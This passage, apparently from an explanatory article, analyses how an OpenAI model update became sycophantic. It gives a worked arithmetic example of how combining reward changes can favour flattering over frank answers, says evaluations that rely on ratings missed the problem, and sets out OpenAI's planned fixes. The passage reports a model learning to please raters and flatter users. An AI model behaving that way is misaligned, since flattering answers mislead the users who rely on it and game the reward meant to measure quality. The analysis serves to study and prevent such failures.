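The company also says that each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. A hypothetical example shows how changes that are harmless alone can cause harm together. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank response 2 points above a flattering one, and user ratings score the flattering one 3 points higher. If the new reward is 70 per cent primary signal and 30 per cent ratings, the frank response still scores 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5 points higher. Suppose another change in the same update halves the frank response's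 lead on the primary signal. With that change alone, the frank response still leads by 1 point. With both changes, the flattering response scores 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 points higher.

OpenAI tested the trained model, so reliance on stored responses doesn't explain why it missed the problem. Its evaluations of behaviour generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. The user trial relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the new reward signal also consisted of ratings. A model that learns to please raters should therefore do well in such a trial. For this reason, Lamparth and colleagues recommend a judge whose standards are independent of the reward.

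Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI weighed this feedback against the good metrics and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

These accounts are weaker evidence about causes than the length experiment. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison of models trained with and without the ratings signal, so the thumbs-up data may have been the main cause or a minor one. OpenAI also says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though there is no evidence that it does so broadly. Still, the episode shows that a harmful side effect of this kind can get past a leading company's review process and appear in a large model.

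OpenAI first planned to change the feedback by giving long-term satisfaction more weight, to steer the model away from sycophancy in training and in the system prompt, and to let users adjust the model's personality. In its second account, OpenAI says it will also test for sycophancy before approving a release and try some updates with volunteers first. Problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality can now block a release even when the user trials look good. OpenAI also commits to giving more weight to experts who simply talk to the model. A test for sycophancy would catch a repeat of this failure, but the next reward change may affect a trait that has no test yet. In April, the testers' vague unease was the only warning OpenAI had before the release.
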